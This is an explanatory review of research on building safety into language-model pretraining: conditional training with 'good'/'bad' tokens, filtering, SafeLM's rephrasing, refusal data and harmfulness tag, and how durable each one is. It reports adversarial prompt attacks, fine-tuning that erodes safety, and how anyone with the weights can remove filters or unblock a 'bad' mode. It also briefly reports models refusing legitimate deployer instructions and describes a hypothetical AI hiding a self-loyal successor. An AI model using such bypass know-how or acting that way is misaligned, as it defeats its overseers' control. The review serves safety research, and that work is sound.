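# Pretraining with human preferences and safety pretraining, two forerunners of alignment pretraining

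## Background: why alignment was left until after pretraining

Pretraining with human preferences and safety pretraining are methods of teaching a language model to avoid harmful text while it is still learning language, in the first stage of its training. Developers usually finish training a model on a huge, mostly unsorted body of text before they work on its alignment (whether it behaves as people want). *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method. Maini and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the second in 2025, along with a small model named SafeLM. In 2026 other researchers extended the idea to what models read about AI itself and called this alignment pretraining.

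### From next-token prediction to an assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single predictions:

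p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, called the loss, over trillions of tokens, most of which come from the web. Dolma, an open corpus of three trillion tokens that Barolo uses as an example, takes 85.3% of its text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The model writes by drawing a token from its own probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

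This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since web pages contain both patterns.

Many developers now use roughly the last tenth of pretraining for midtraining. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe this as a phase in which developers introduce better data, adjust the optimisation schedule and lengthen the text a model can handle at once. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. Post-training follows, often on a dataset orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus. Developers fine-tune the base model on example conversations and commonly add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language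 model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Post-training became the standard stage for alignment because it worked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback, and reported that people preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Developers could get that improvement without repeating the expensive pretraining stage.

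### Why a base model imitates bad text

The pretraining loss does not measure the quality of text. If an insult is the most likely continuation of a quarrel, the model lowers its loss by predicting the insult. A base model that has learned its task well will therefore continue bad text with more bad text. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model given sloppy code likewise tends to complete it with more sloppy code, even if the user wanted good code.

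Language models can also produce toxic text from harmless openings. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentence openings from web text and had five models continue each one 25 times. They scored the results with Perspective API, an automated classifier of rude or disrespectful language. For harmless openings, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. GPT-3 (50%) did no better than a small version of GPT-2 (48%). A single continuation is toxic much less often.

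A little toxic text is enough to produce this. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic. The figure for C4, a cleaned web corpus, was 0.6%. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model on C4, and it still had a 44% chance of producing a toxic continuation of the harmless openings.

### The remedies before 2023

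Developers could remove bad text from the training data, screen the model's output, or fine-tune the model after pretraining. The two toxicity studies evaluated versions of all three methods on the same test. The table shows the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, before and after each method was applied.

| Remedy | Harmless openings | Toxic openings | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
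| Strictest filter on training data | 44% → 17% | 87% → 41% | Welbl and colleagues |
| Filter on outputs | 44% → 5% | 87% → 31% | Welbl and colleagues |
| List of banned words | 48% → 43% | 88% → 81% | Gehman and colleagues |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 48% → 23% | 88% → 59% | Gehman and colleagues |
| Further training with "toxic" and "non-toxic" markers | 48% → 44% | 88% → 84% | Gehman and colleagues |

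Filtering the data made models less capable. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues used left only 22% of the documents. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model then predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of the damage was close to what the filter was meant to do, since the model's loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents and by only 7% on the least toxic, but the drop on LAMBADA was in ordinary ability. This filter removed far more harmless text than toxic text, and milder filters did less harm. Models trained on little toxic text also become worse at recognising it. Welbl and colleagues saw a modest drop of this kind, and the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites later work with the same finding.

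Filtering can also introduce social bias. Toxicity classifiers tend to flag text that mentions minority identities or is written in African-American English, whether or not it is offensive, so filters built on them remove that text too. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised loss more on African-American English than on white-aligned English, and more on text about women than on text about men, although the unfiltered model had handled those two equally well. Other remedies have the same problem if they rely on the same labels. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined fine-tuning and steering during generation, and traced the poorer handling of minority dialect to biased toxicity data.

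Output filters scored best in the table. Welbl and colleagues' filter sampled up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier accepted, or the least toxic if it accepted none. But a filter doesn't change the underlying model, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The methods were also unreliable in the worst cases. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model they tested to produce highly toxic text, including the detoxified ones. A more elaborate method, which used a classifier to steer the model's internal state during generation, took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

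Fine-tuning on curated examples or human feedback changes the model itself, but it is unclear how deep the change goes. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that large models forget their training data slowly, and that larger models forget it more slowly. More direct evidence came only after their paper. From late 2023 on, several groups found that a little further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, could weaken a model's safety training.

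### Control codes

One older technique was to keep the bad text and label it. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text marked with control codes, which are short labels for the source or type of a passage. The model learned p(x | c), the probability of a text given its code, instead of p(x), so users could choose a code when generating text. The codes "Reviews" and "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Training on one-star reviews did not harm the five-star mode, and presumably helped the model learn the difference.

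Conditional training replaces the star ratings with "good" and "bad" markers. Gehman and colleagues' version, in the last row of the table, barely worked. But they added the markers only after GPT-2 had finished pretraining, on about 150,000 documents, and marked whole documents. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues marked individual sentences or lines throughout pretraining.

### Alignment pretraining

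Alignment pretraining means choosing or writing pretraining data so that a model starts post-training inclined to behave well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe the target as the model's "alignment prior", the distribution of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role, such as an AI assistant.

An added document might be a short news story in which a laboratory asks an AI system to design its successor. The system could make the successor loyal to its own preferences and hide this from the evaluators, but it follows the developers' written specification, and the story explains why.

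The two earlier projects dealt with harmful content on any subject, such as insults, private data and dangerous instructions. Alignment pretraining focuses on training text about AI, out of concern that a model told it is an AI assistant will act like the AI systems described in that text. A toxicity filter doesn't address this concern, because a novel about a treacherous computer may contain no offensive language.

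### Four things "durable" can mean

Advocates of all these methods hope that safety learned early is more durable. That can stand for four separate claims:

1. Early training beats late training on the same signal. The test compares two models, one that had the safety signal throughout pretraining and one that had it only near the end.
2. The effect survives post-training. After identical post-training, the model with the special pretraining is still safer than an ordinary one.
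3. The effect survives benign fine-tuning, such as a customer's further training on school mathematics.
4. The effect survives deliberate attack, whether by prompts written to break the model or by hostile fine-tuning on harmful examples.

The first claim concerns only how good a model is when training stops. A model could be better than others at that point and still lose all of its advantage in an afternoon of fine-tuning. The fourth claim is the hardest to establish, because the attacker picks the method, and someone with the weights can keep training until the safeguard fails. It also matters whether a model keeps its performance or only its lead over an ordinary one, since the lead may remain while both get much worse.

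### Why pretrained tendencies might persist

The main theoretical support for starting early comes from *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It argues that models are elastic, meaning that further fine-tuning after alignment training tends to move them back towards their pretrained behaviour.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has fitted a very large dataset (pretraining) and a small one (alignment), and then meets a still smaller third. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to each of the first two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times faster. They compare this to two springs joined end to end under the same pull, where the stiff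 one hardly stretches and the weak one gives way:

F ∝ |D| · ΔD_KL

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and corresponds to stiffness, and ΔD_KL is how far the model's distribution has moved from that dataset's.

In one set of experiments, they saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained versions towards each other's answers. Training a later version towards an earlier one's answers was easier than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly (a loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In another set, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety fell faster and they ended up less safe. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (they tested three sizes, up to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining.

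If this is right, a model that learns good behaviour in pretraining should revert to something better, and Tice and colleagues cite the result for this reason. The theorem gives this argument less support than it may seem to, because it describes a model fitted to all the datasets together. In that setting, a dataset's size protects it, and the order of training has no effect. A small safety set mixed into pretraining would therefore still have little protection. Ji and colleagues also assume a particular statistical form for the data, and they did not test elasticity across the whole of pretraining and alignment.

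Later work has made the picture less tidy. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a rebound that depends on the model's current state and makes no direct reference to pretraining. In the simplest case it is

−p · Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) · Σbᵢ²

where p is the probability of an aligned answer, and the aᵢ and bᵢ are the next-token probabilities within aligned and non-aligned answers. When p is high the first term dominates and pushes alignment down; when p is low the second pushes it up. Bad behaviour should then be unstable too, and in their experiments a few steps of benign training largely removed misalignment that earlier fine-tuning had put in. The sums are largest when the probability sits on a few tokens, which predicts that narrow training wears off faster. Models trained on refusals from a fixed template did lose their safety faster than models trained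 on varied ones, even when the later data had nothing to do with safety.

Huang and colleagues also found that training leaves a trace after it is reversed, which a pull towards pretraining does not explain. They trained a behaviour in, trained it out until the model scored as it had at the start, and then trained it in again. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the model relearned. This held for both safe and misaligned behaviour, so a model can score normally on a test and still be a few training steps away from misbehaving again. All of these results come from fine-tuning models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the experiments test the theory's predictions without measuring its forces directly.

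*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes most of the reversion to training examples whose target answers are far from what the aligned model would have written. Some trained behaviour also persists when developers might want it to change. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) reports that some models kept to their safety decisions despite legitimate instructions from the business deploying them, and that further fine-tuning sometimes made this worse.

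*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tests early training more directly by comparing two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model. One had alignment fine-tuning alone, and the other had first gone through midtraining based on a written specification of how the model should behave. Both then received the same further training on harmless, generic examples. The version with midtraining kept its good behaviour better, which favours the third kind of durability. The result comes from a single run, so it is better evidence that midtraining helps than of how much it helps.

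## 2023: labelling bad text compared with deleting it

Korbak and colleagues wanted a model to learn from bad text without imitating it. They trained models from scratch with ordinary pretraining and with five methods that used a score for each piece of text. Every model had the architecture of GPT-2's smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which scaling research of the time estimated was the most efficient amount for a model of that size. The models were small even for 2023, as GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger.

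### What stood in for human preferences

Nobody read and rated the training text. An automatic scorer did the job in each of three tasks.

| Task | Training text | Scorer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | Probability that a sentence is toxic |
| Avoid personal information | The same | Scrubadub, a detector of private data | Items found per character |
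| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a style checker | Violations per character |

Only Detoxify comes close to modelling what people prefer. Scrubadub flags email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, but also the names of people, places and organisations, so a harmless sentence about a city can count as a leak. Pycodestyle checks how code is laid out, so a tidy program gets a perfect score even if it gives wrong answers.

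### The two objectives

The scorer gives each sentence or line of code, xⁱ, a reward R(xⁱ) equal to minus its bad-content score, so the cleanest text has a reward close to zero. Training maximises each of the two objectives below.

Filtering trains on a document in the ordinary way if its average reward is above a threshold t, and ignores it otherwise:

L(x) = log p(x) if the average of R(x¹), …, R(xⁿ) > t; otherwise 0

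Filtering left less text, so Korbak and colleagues trained the filtered models on the remaining documents several times to reach the same 3.32 billion tokens. In a forum discussion of the paper, they said they had kept the best-scoring 25%, which works out to about four passes.

Conditional training keeps every document and puts a marker cⁱ in front of each sentence:

L(x) = log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

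The marker is "good" if R(xⁱ) ≥ t and "bad" if not. Both are new tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the model predicts them along with the words. It therefore learns which sentences tend to be marked "good" and what kind of text follows that marker. Korbak and colleagues found that marking sentences worked much better than marking whole documents, as earlier users of control codes had done. They also left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability and barely increased bad output.

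### One document under both methods

The document below and its toxicity scores are invented. The thresholds come from the toxicity experiments, which used 0.00056 for a sentence in conditional training and 0.00078 for a document's average in filtering.

| Sentence | Toxicity | Conditional training | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again this morning. | 0.0009 | "bad" + sentence | Deleted |
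| The driver is a useless idiot. | 0.95 | "bad" + sentence | Deleted |
| The next one leaves at nine. | 0.0005 | "good" + sentence | Deleted |

The document's average is 0.317, about 400 times the limit, so the filtered model never trains on any of it. Without the insult, the other two sentences would average 0.0007 and the filter would keep them. At this threshold, the filter removes any document of up to about 1,200 sentences with a single sentence scoring 0.95, even if all the others score zero.

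Conditional training keeps all three sentences in the model's training data. The first is harmless but still counts as "bad" because the threshold is very strict. "Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" puts the share of "good" sentences at only about 5%. The third is an example of a calm sentence coming after an insult, and a model trained on filtered data will get fewer of those.

To generate text, the developer puts the "good" marker at the start and lets the model continue. In the two prose tasks, Korbak and colleagues set the probability of both markers to zero so the model could not switch to "bad" halfway through. For code, they blocked only "bad", let the model put "good" in front of each new line, and removed the markers afterwards.

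Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, describes the result with Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) · p(good | x)

The model learns to imitate ordinary web text, reweighted by the chance that the scorer would approve of it. In their forum post, Korbak and colleagues argue that this is safer than reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards whatever scores highest and so rewards it for finding the scorer's mistakes. Conditional training only teaches the model to produce the kind of text that passed, so there is no advantage in scoring far above the threshold. The model also never trains on its own output. They present these arguments as hypotheses, which the experiments did not test.

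### Three other ways to use the scores

Unlikelihood training treats good sentences as usual but lowers the probability of each token in bad ones. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's contribution to training by exp(R(xⁱ)/β), so cleaner text counts for more, and the constant β sets how much more. Advantage-weighted regression is similar but first subtracts the model's own estimate of the reward, so a sentence counts for more when it is cleaner than estimated.

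### Results for safety and ability

To measure bad output, Korbak and colleagues had each model generate 4,096 short texts without a prompt and averaged their scores. Average toxicity was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as much. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training stopped, so more data would probably have lowered them further.

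Filtering came first or second at reducing bad output in every task, and it beat conditional training on Python style. The two reward-weighted methods barely reduced bad output. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but helped only slightly on the other two tasks.

The main measure of general ability was how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3 (or, for code, from Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on programs):

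D ≈ (1/N) · Σ log [p_GPT-3(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ)]

The xᵢ are N = 4,096 texts written by GPT-3. A smaller D means that the small model assigns these texts a higher probability on average. Filtering had the highest D of any method in two of the three tasks, personal information and Python style. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both cleanliness and closeness to GPT-3 in the same task.

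But closeness to GPT-3 is a rough guide to ability. As the paper acknowledges, the measure favours ordinary pretraining because GPT-3 was trained that way. In the code experiments, for example, filtering moved the model furthest from Codex. Yet on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the filtered model was the only feedback-trained model to match ordinary pretraining when given 100 attempts per problem. Conditional training did no better on HumanEval than filtering or either reward-weighted method, and sometimes did worse.

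The language tests favour conditional training, though not by much. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, its accuracy was slightly above that of ordinary pretraining, while most other methods lost accuracy, especially in the toxicity task. Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, to see how much useful knowledge each method had left in the model. These are the average scores:

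| Method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with no pretraining scored 53.4. The scores for conditional training and filtering differed by about as much as scores from repeated runs, so deleting three quarters of the documents did little damage on this test. Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter did much more damage. The two experiments differed in model size, data and tests, and repeating the clean text may have made up for some of what the filter removed.

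All the safety scores are less reliable because the same scorer labelled the training text and graded the output. If Detoxify misses a type of insult, it labels that insult "good" in the training data, the model learns to write it, and the final test misses it again. Welbl and colleagues had avoided this problem only in their output filter, which used a different classifier from the one that graded the results. The thirteenfold drop in toxicity therefore covers only what Detoxify detects, and the true improvement could well be smaller. It's unlikely to be zero, since much toxic language is easy to spot.

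### Feedback throughout, or only at the end

Korbak and colleagues also tested the usual practice of adding feedback late. They took copies of the ordinary models after 50% and after 90% of the training tokens, and trained them on the rest with the feedback methods. All the models processed the same text in the same order. For personal information, the final scores were:

| Part of training with feedback | Tokens with feedback | Score (lower is better) |
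|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% | about 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper is inconsistent about the last row. One sentence, which Korbak repeats in the thesis, attributes the score of 0.0023 to fine-tuning on "3.3B tokens", but that is the whole training budget. The description of the experiment gives 300 million tokens, and the figures give 330 million, a tenth of 3.32 billion. The same passage calls full pretraining "two to three times more effective" than the short fine-tuning run late in training, but the scores differ by a factor of about 1.8.

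Full conditional training also beat the late runs on toxicity by a wide margin. The late runs did worse on Python style too, but the paper claims a significant gap only for the other two tasks.

This is evidence that early training works better than late training on the same signal, which is the first of the four meanings of durability. But it doesn't isolate timing, because the model with early feedback received twice as much feedback as one late model and ten times as much as the other. The paper links alignment to the amount of feedback a model receives. Isolating timing would require giving two models the same number of labelled tokens, one at the start of training and the other at the end.

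The late models also had to learn the two markers as new vocabulary, and Korbak and colleagues report that this made both behaviour and ability noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens. If the same thing happened in the short run, it affected nearly a third of that run's 330 million tokens. But even 10% was a large share by the standards of the time. The paper cites a project that used between 0.2% and 1.6% of the training budget for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions.

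The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but dropped it because the results were worse than those of supervised fine-tuning, which may reflect the small models or the tuning. The paper therefore can't show that conditional pretraining beats the method developers used. They didn't expect conditional pretraining to replace that method. In the forum post, they write that pretraining with feedback would probably need more data than reinforcement learning to produce a usable assistant, but could reduce how much reinforcement learning is needed afterwards. Korbak compares alignment methods to the layers of a wedding cake, with pretraining at the bottom.

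*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* explains the advantage of early feedback with the "Fresh Start Hypothesis", the idea that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. The paper acknowledges that it has no strong evidence for this. The studies it cites found that models retain old training data while learning something unrelated. Models might forget faster when the new training actively pushes against the old behaviour, as it did in this paper's experiments.

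These results don't show that the safety lasts. The main experiments measured bad output at the end of pretraining, but didn't test whether the low scores survived ordinary post-training or harmless fine-tuning. The fine-tuning on GLUE doesn't show this either, because it turned the models into classifiers and tested their accuracy, not the text they wrote. The closest evidence is a plot in the appendix that tracks toxicity when training switches from conditional training to ordinary pretraining halfway through, but the main text draws no conclusion from it.

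### Adversarial prompts

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models against deliberate attacks by prompting. They started with a pool of prompts likely to cause bad output and measured how badly the model responded to each. They then gave InstructGPT four of the prompts, with those that drew worse responses more likely to be chosen, and had it write 20 similar ones. They repeated this for ten rounds and ran the whole procedure ten times for each model and task.

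On toxicity and personal information, the models with conditional training did up to ten times better than ordinary ones, even after ten rounds of attack. Early feedback also helped. On personal information, the model that had feedback throughout training took ten rounds to produce as much bad output as a model that had it only late in training did after one. But bad output kept rising in every model throughout the attack, with no clear plateau, so the tests don't show how much a more patient attacker could achieve.

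Results for the most successful single prompts are more mixed than the averages. For toxicity, the best attack on the ordinary model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. For personal information, the best prompt scored higher against the model with conditional training (0.058) than against the ordinary model (0.036). The successful prompts against the conditionally trained model were lists of similar email addresses, which the model presumably continued. Its predictions depend on the text after the "good" marker as well as on the marker itself, and a long run of addresses is strong evidence that another will follow.

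### The usable "bad" mode

Teaching a model to write "good" text on request also teaches it to write "bad" text. Readers raised this soon after the paper appeared, and one asked whether Korbak and colleagues had tried prompting the models with the "bad" marker. They replied in the forum discussion that they had, and that the models do tend to produce toxic text after it. They added that text labelled "bad" isn't always bad, since about 95% of sentences carried that label.

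If 95% of the sentences are labelled "bad", their average toxicity can be at most about 5% higher than that of the whole corpus. The "bad" mode of these models should therefore behave much like an ordinary base model, which anyone can download. A bad mode is a more serious worry with narrower labels. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, an enthusiastic forum post about the paper, proposes separate tags for deceit, criminality and power-seeking, and a model trained that way would have a much more concentrated bad mode.

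How dangerous this is depends on who controls the markers. A company that runs the model on its own servers can insert "good" and block "bad" for every user. It could also watch for bad output, as the same post suggests, by checking how much probability the model gave to "bad" before the block. Anyone who has the weights can remove the block. One proposal in the discussion of the paper was to delete the "bad" token from the vocabulary and the weights before release, so that a user would have to rediscover it. This would stop casual misuse, but the model would still contain what it had learned about bad text, and the paper reports no test of how hard the token is to recover. A filtered model has no "bad" marker to unblock, though it has also had less training in recognising bad text.

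In the comments on *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, one reader objected that a model unable to write "bad" text might also be unable to warn anyone about bad things. The reply was that labels should distinguish doing something from mentioning it, so a truthful report that someone else is lying should not get a deceit tag. A style checker or toxicity classifier can't reliably make this distinction, so the labelling would need a much more capable model, which takes more compute to run over a whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues expect labelling to keep needing little compute compared with pretraining, because the scorer can be far smaller than the model being trained. Developers can also reuse the labels in later training runs. But if they change their minds about what counts as bad, they have to label the corpus and pretrain the model again.

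### Control tokens in PaLM 2

Google used a version of the technique the same year in PaLM 2, a large commercial model. Korbak and colleagues cite its technical report as follow-up work that got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. If so, the method works in models far larger than theirs, and developers could avoid much of the labelling. The published account doesn't give outsiders enough detail to check how well it worked. *Dolma* (2024), which reviews what developers disclose about their training data, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API but did not give the threshold, the length of text it scored, or enough detail about the control tokens for anyone to reproduce the method.

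## 2025: rewriting, refusing and tagging harmful web text

Korbak and colleagues labelled or deleted bad text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also rewrote such text, and they tested whether the resulting safety survived later training, which Korbak and colleagues had not done. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters, about fourteen times as many as the 2023 models. They copied the training setup of SmolLM2, an open model of the same size, whose corpus combines educational web pages with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks.

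### Scoring the web

The pipeline first scores web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the score determines how the text is used. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, scored a sample of pages and gave a short reason for each score.

| Score | Typical content | Use in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children | Keep as it is |
| 1 | Mild swearing, mentions of alcohol | Rephrase |
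| 2 | Minor insults, medical or financial advice without a disclaimer | Rephrase |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, brief mentions of self-harm | Rephrase |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts | Turn into refusals and moral lessons |

Two cheaper models scored the full corpus: Qwen 2.5 7B, an open language model given the same instructions, and a small classifier trained on the scored sample. Each text got the higher of the two scores, so it counted as safe only if both models gave it 0.

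Small language models sometimes rated harmless text as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses because of "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for kindergartens, with "illegal activity" as the reason. Maini and colleagues didn't use either model for scoring, but the pair they chose also tended to score harmless text too high. They accepted this to keep as much unsafe text as possible out of the safe set. The rubric is much broader than the toxicity classifier of 2023, since it covers dangerous advice and extremism as well as rude language.

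### Rephrasing

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote unsafe text, producing more than 100 billion tokens. The instructions asked for a randomly chosen format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between parent and child, mostly for middle-school students. The new version had to keep the main ideas, explain why any sensitive idea was sensitive, and contain no sentence that would be harmful out of context. When early instructions asked for a summary or a disclaimer, the rewritten text lost important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked better.

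The paper's example is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is website clutter, such as an image count and a request to sign in. In the rewritten version, a child asks about a picture of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that these killings were called lynchings, that they are a painful part of the country's history, and that racism was often behind them.

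The rewritten version adds moral comment, which the original lacks, but it also changes the facts. The part of the conversation printed in the paper leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenir trade, and adds trees, which the original doesn't mention (the mob used a lamp post). One example can't show how common such errors are, though people could check only a tiny part of 100 billion tokens.

### Refusals and moral lessons

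Maini and colleagues turned text with a score of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses, gives a reason and, where appropriate, suggests an alternative. They call this dataset RefuseWeb. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and roles, such as student and teacher, to make the dialogues more diverse.

Llama 3.1 8B also turned the dialogues into articles in the style of educational websites and ethics blogs. These moral-education articles use the third person to explain the principle behind a refusal, so the lesson appears outside conversations too.

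RefuseWeb closely resembles the refusal examples that developers use in post-training, so any benefit from it may come from giving SafeLM more refusal training, not only from giving it earlier.

### The harmfulness tag

The pipeline also marks unsafe text, and only unsafe text, with a special token called the harmfulness tag. Maini and colleagues inserted the tag at random positions in each unsafe passage, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, or about 50 tags per 1,000 tokens. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

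With Korbak and colleagues' markers, a developer could request good text by starting with "good". The harmfulness tag has no "good" counterpart, so it works as a detector instead. Since the tags are scattered at random through unsafe text and appear nowhere else, a model can predict them well only by estimating whether the text so far is unsafe. For a model that has learned this perfectly, the relation is roughly

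p(tag | text) ≈ 0.05 · p(unsafe | text)

The probability of a tag would then be about 5% in a passage that is certainly unsafe and zero in one that is certainly safe.

### SafeBeam

SafeBeam uses this probability while the model is writing. It is a form of beam search, which develops several continuations, called beams, side by side and returns the most probable one at the end. Each step adds one token:

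1. Extend every beam with several likely next tokens to get a set of candidates.
2. Calculate the total log-probability of each candidate, as in ordinary beam search.
3. Calculate the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next after each candidate.
4. Drop the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
5. Keep the most probable of the remaining candidates as the new beams.

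In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, a follow-up by the same team, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran SafeBeam with ten beams and 256 tokens, which they describe as the original settings. To keep ten beams after dropping half the candidates, SafeBeam must evaluate at least twenty candidates per token, whereas ordinary sampling follows a single continuation. Maini and colleagues nevertheless call the check on the next token lightweight.

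The rule also compares candidates only with each other, so SafeBeam keeps the less harmful half even when every candidate is harmful, and drops half even when every candidate is harmless. As with any output filter, anyone who has the weights can run the model without SafeBeam.

### Main results

Maini and colleagues measured attack success at three stages. First, they gave the base models harmful requests reworded as text to complete. Next, they fine-tuned all the models on the same mix of conversations and safety examples, plus some tagged examples for the models with the tag, and tested them on harmful requests from four standard benchmarks. Finally, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated the test.

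| Model | Base model | After safety tuning | After school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

Both of the paper's headline results depend on SafeBeam. The text reports 44% for the standard base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one, but the second figure is 28.8% without SafeBeam. The other result is a fall from 38.8% to 8.4% (8.3% in the chart), but only to 23.0% without SafeBeam.

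Maini and colleagues repeat the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They mention using the tag to steer the model during generation, but not that the figures were measured after the mathematics training. A reader could easily mistake 38.8% for the score of an ordinary model with safety tuning, but that model scored only 1.6% before the mathematics training.

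Ordinary safety tuning worked very well until the benign fine-tuning undid most of its effect. The fine-tuning also weakened SafeLM's safety, but to a lesser degree. Maini and colleagues call the increase for safety-pretrained models "marginal", but without SafeBeam the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. They also write that the rate for standard models nearly quadrupled, but it rose about 24-fold.

SafeLM did keep its lead over the standard model. Without SafeBeam, the lead was 15.3 percentage points before post-training and 15.8 points after the mathematics training. The scores right after safety tuning are all too close to zero to show much about the lead at that stage. The benchmarks also use ready-made requests, which test a model much less severely than an attacker who adapts to it would.

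SafeBeam works like an output filter that uses the model's own predictions, but the results don't compare it with a standard model that has a separate filter. It's therefore unclear how much of the improvement from 23.0% to 8.3% required tags in pretraining.

### The contribution of each step

Maini and colleagues also tested the datasets one step at a time. All these scores come after the fine-tuning on school mathematics.

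| Training data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | – |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rephrased text added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Moral-education articles added | 20.0% or 23.0% | −5.1 or −2.1 points |

The paper gives two figures for the last row, 20.0% in the text and 23.0% in the chart. The chart is more likely to be right, because 23.0% is also the score for safety pretraining in the main results. With either figure, moral education produced the smallest gain of the three additions, although the text credits it with the largest. It might have helped more if it had been added first, since the refusals had already covered the same harmful requests.

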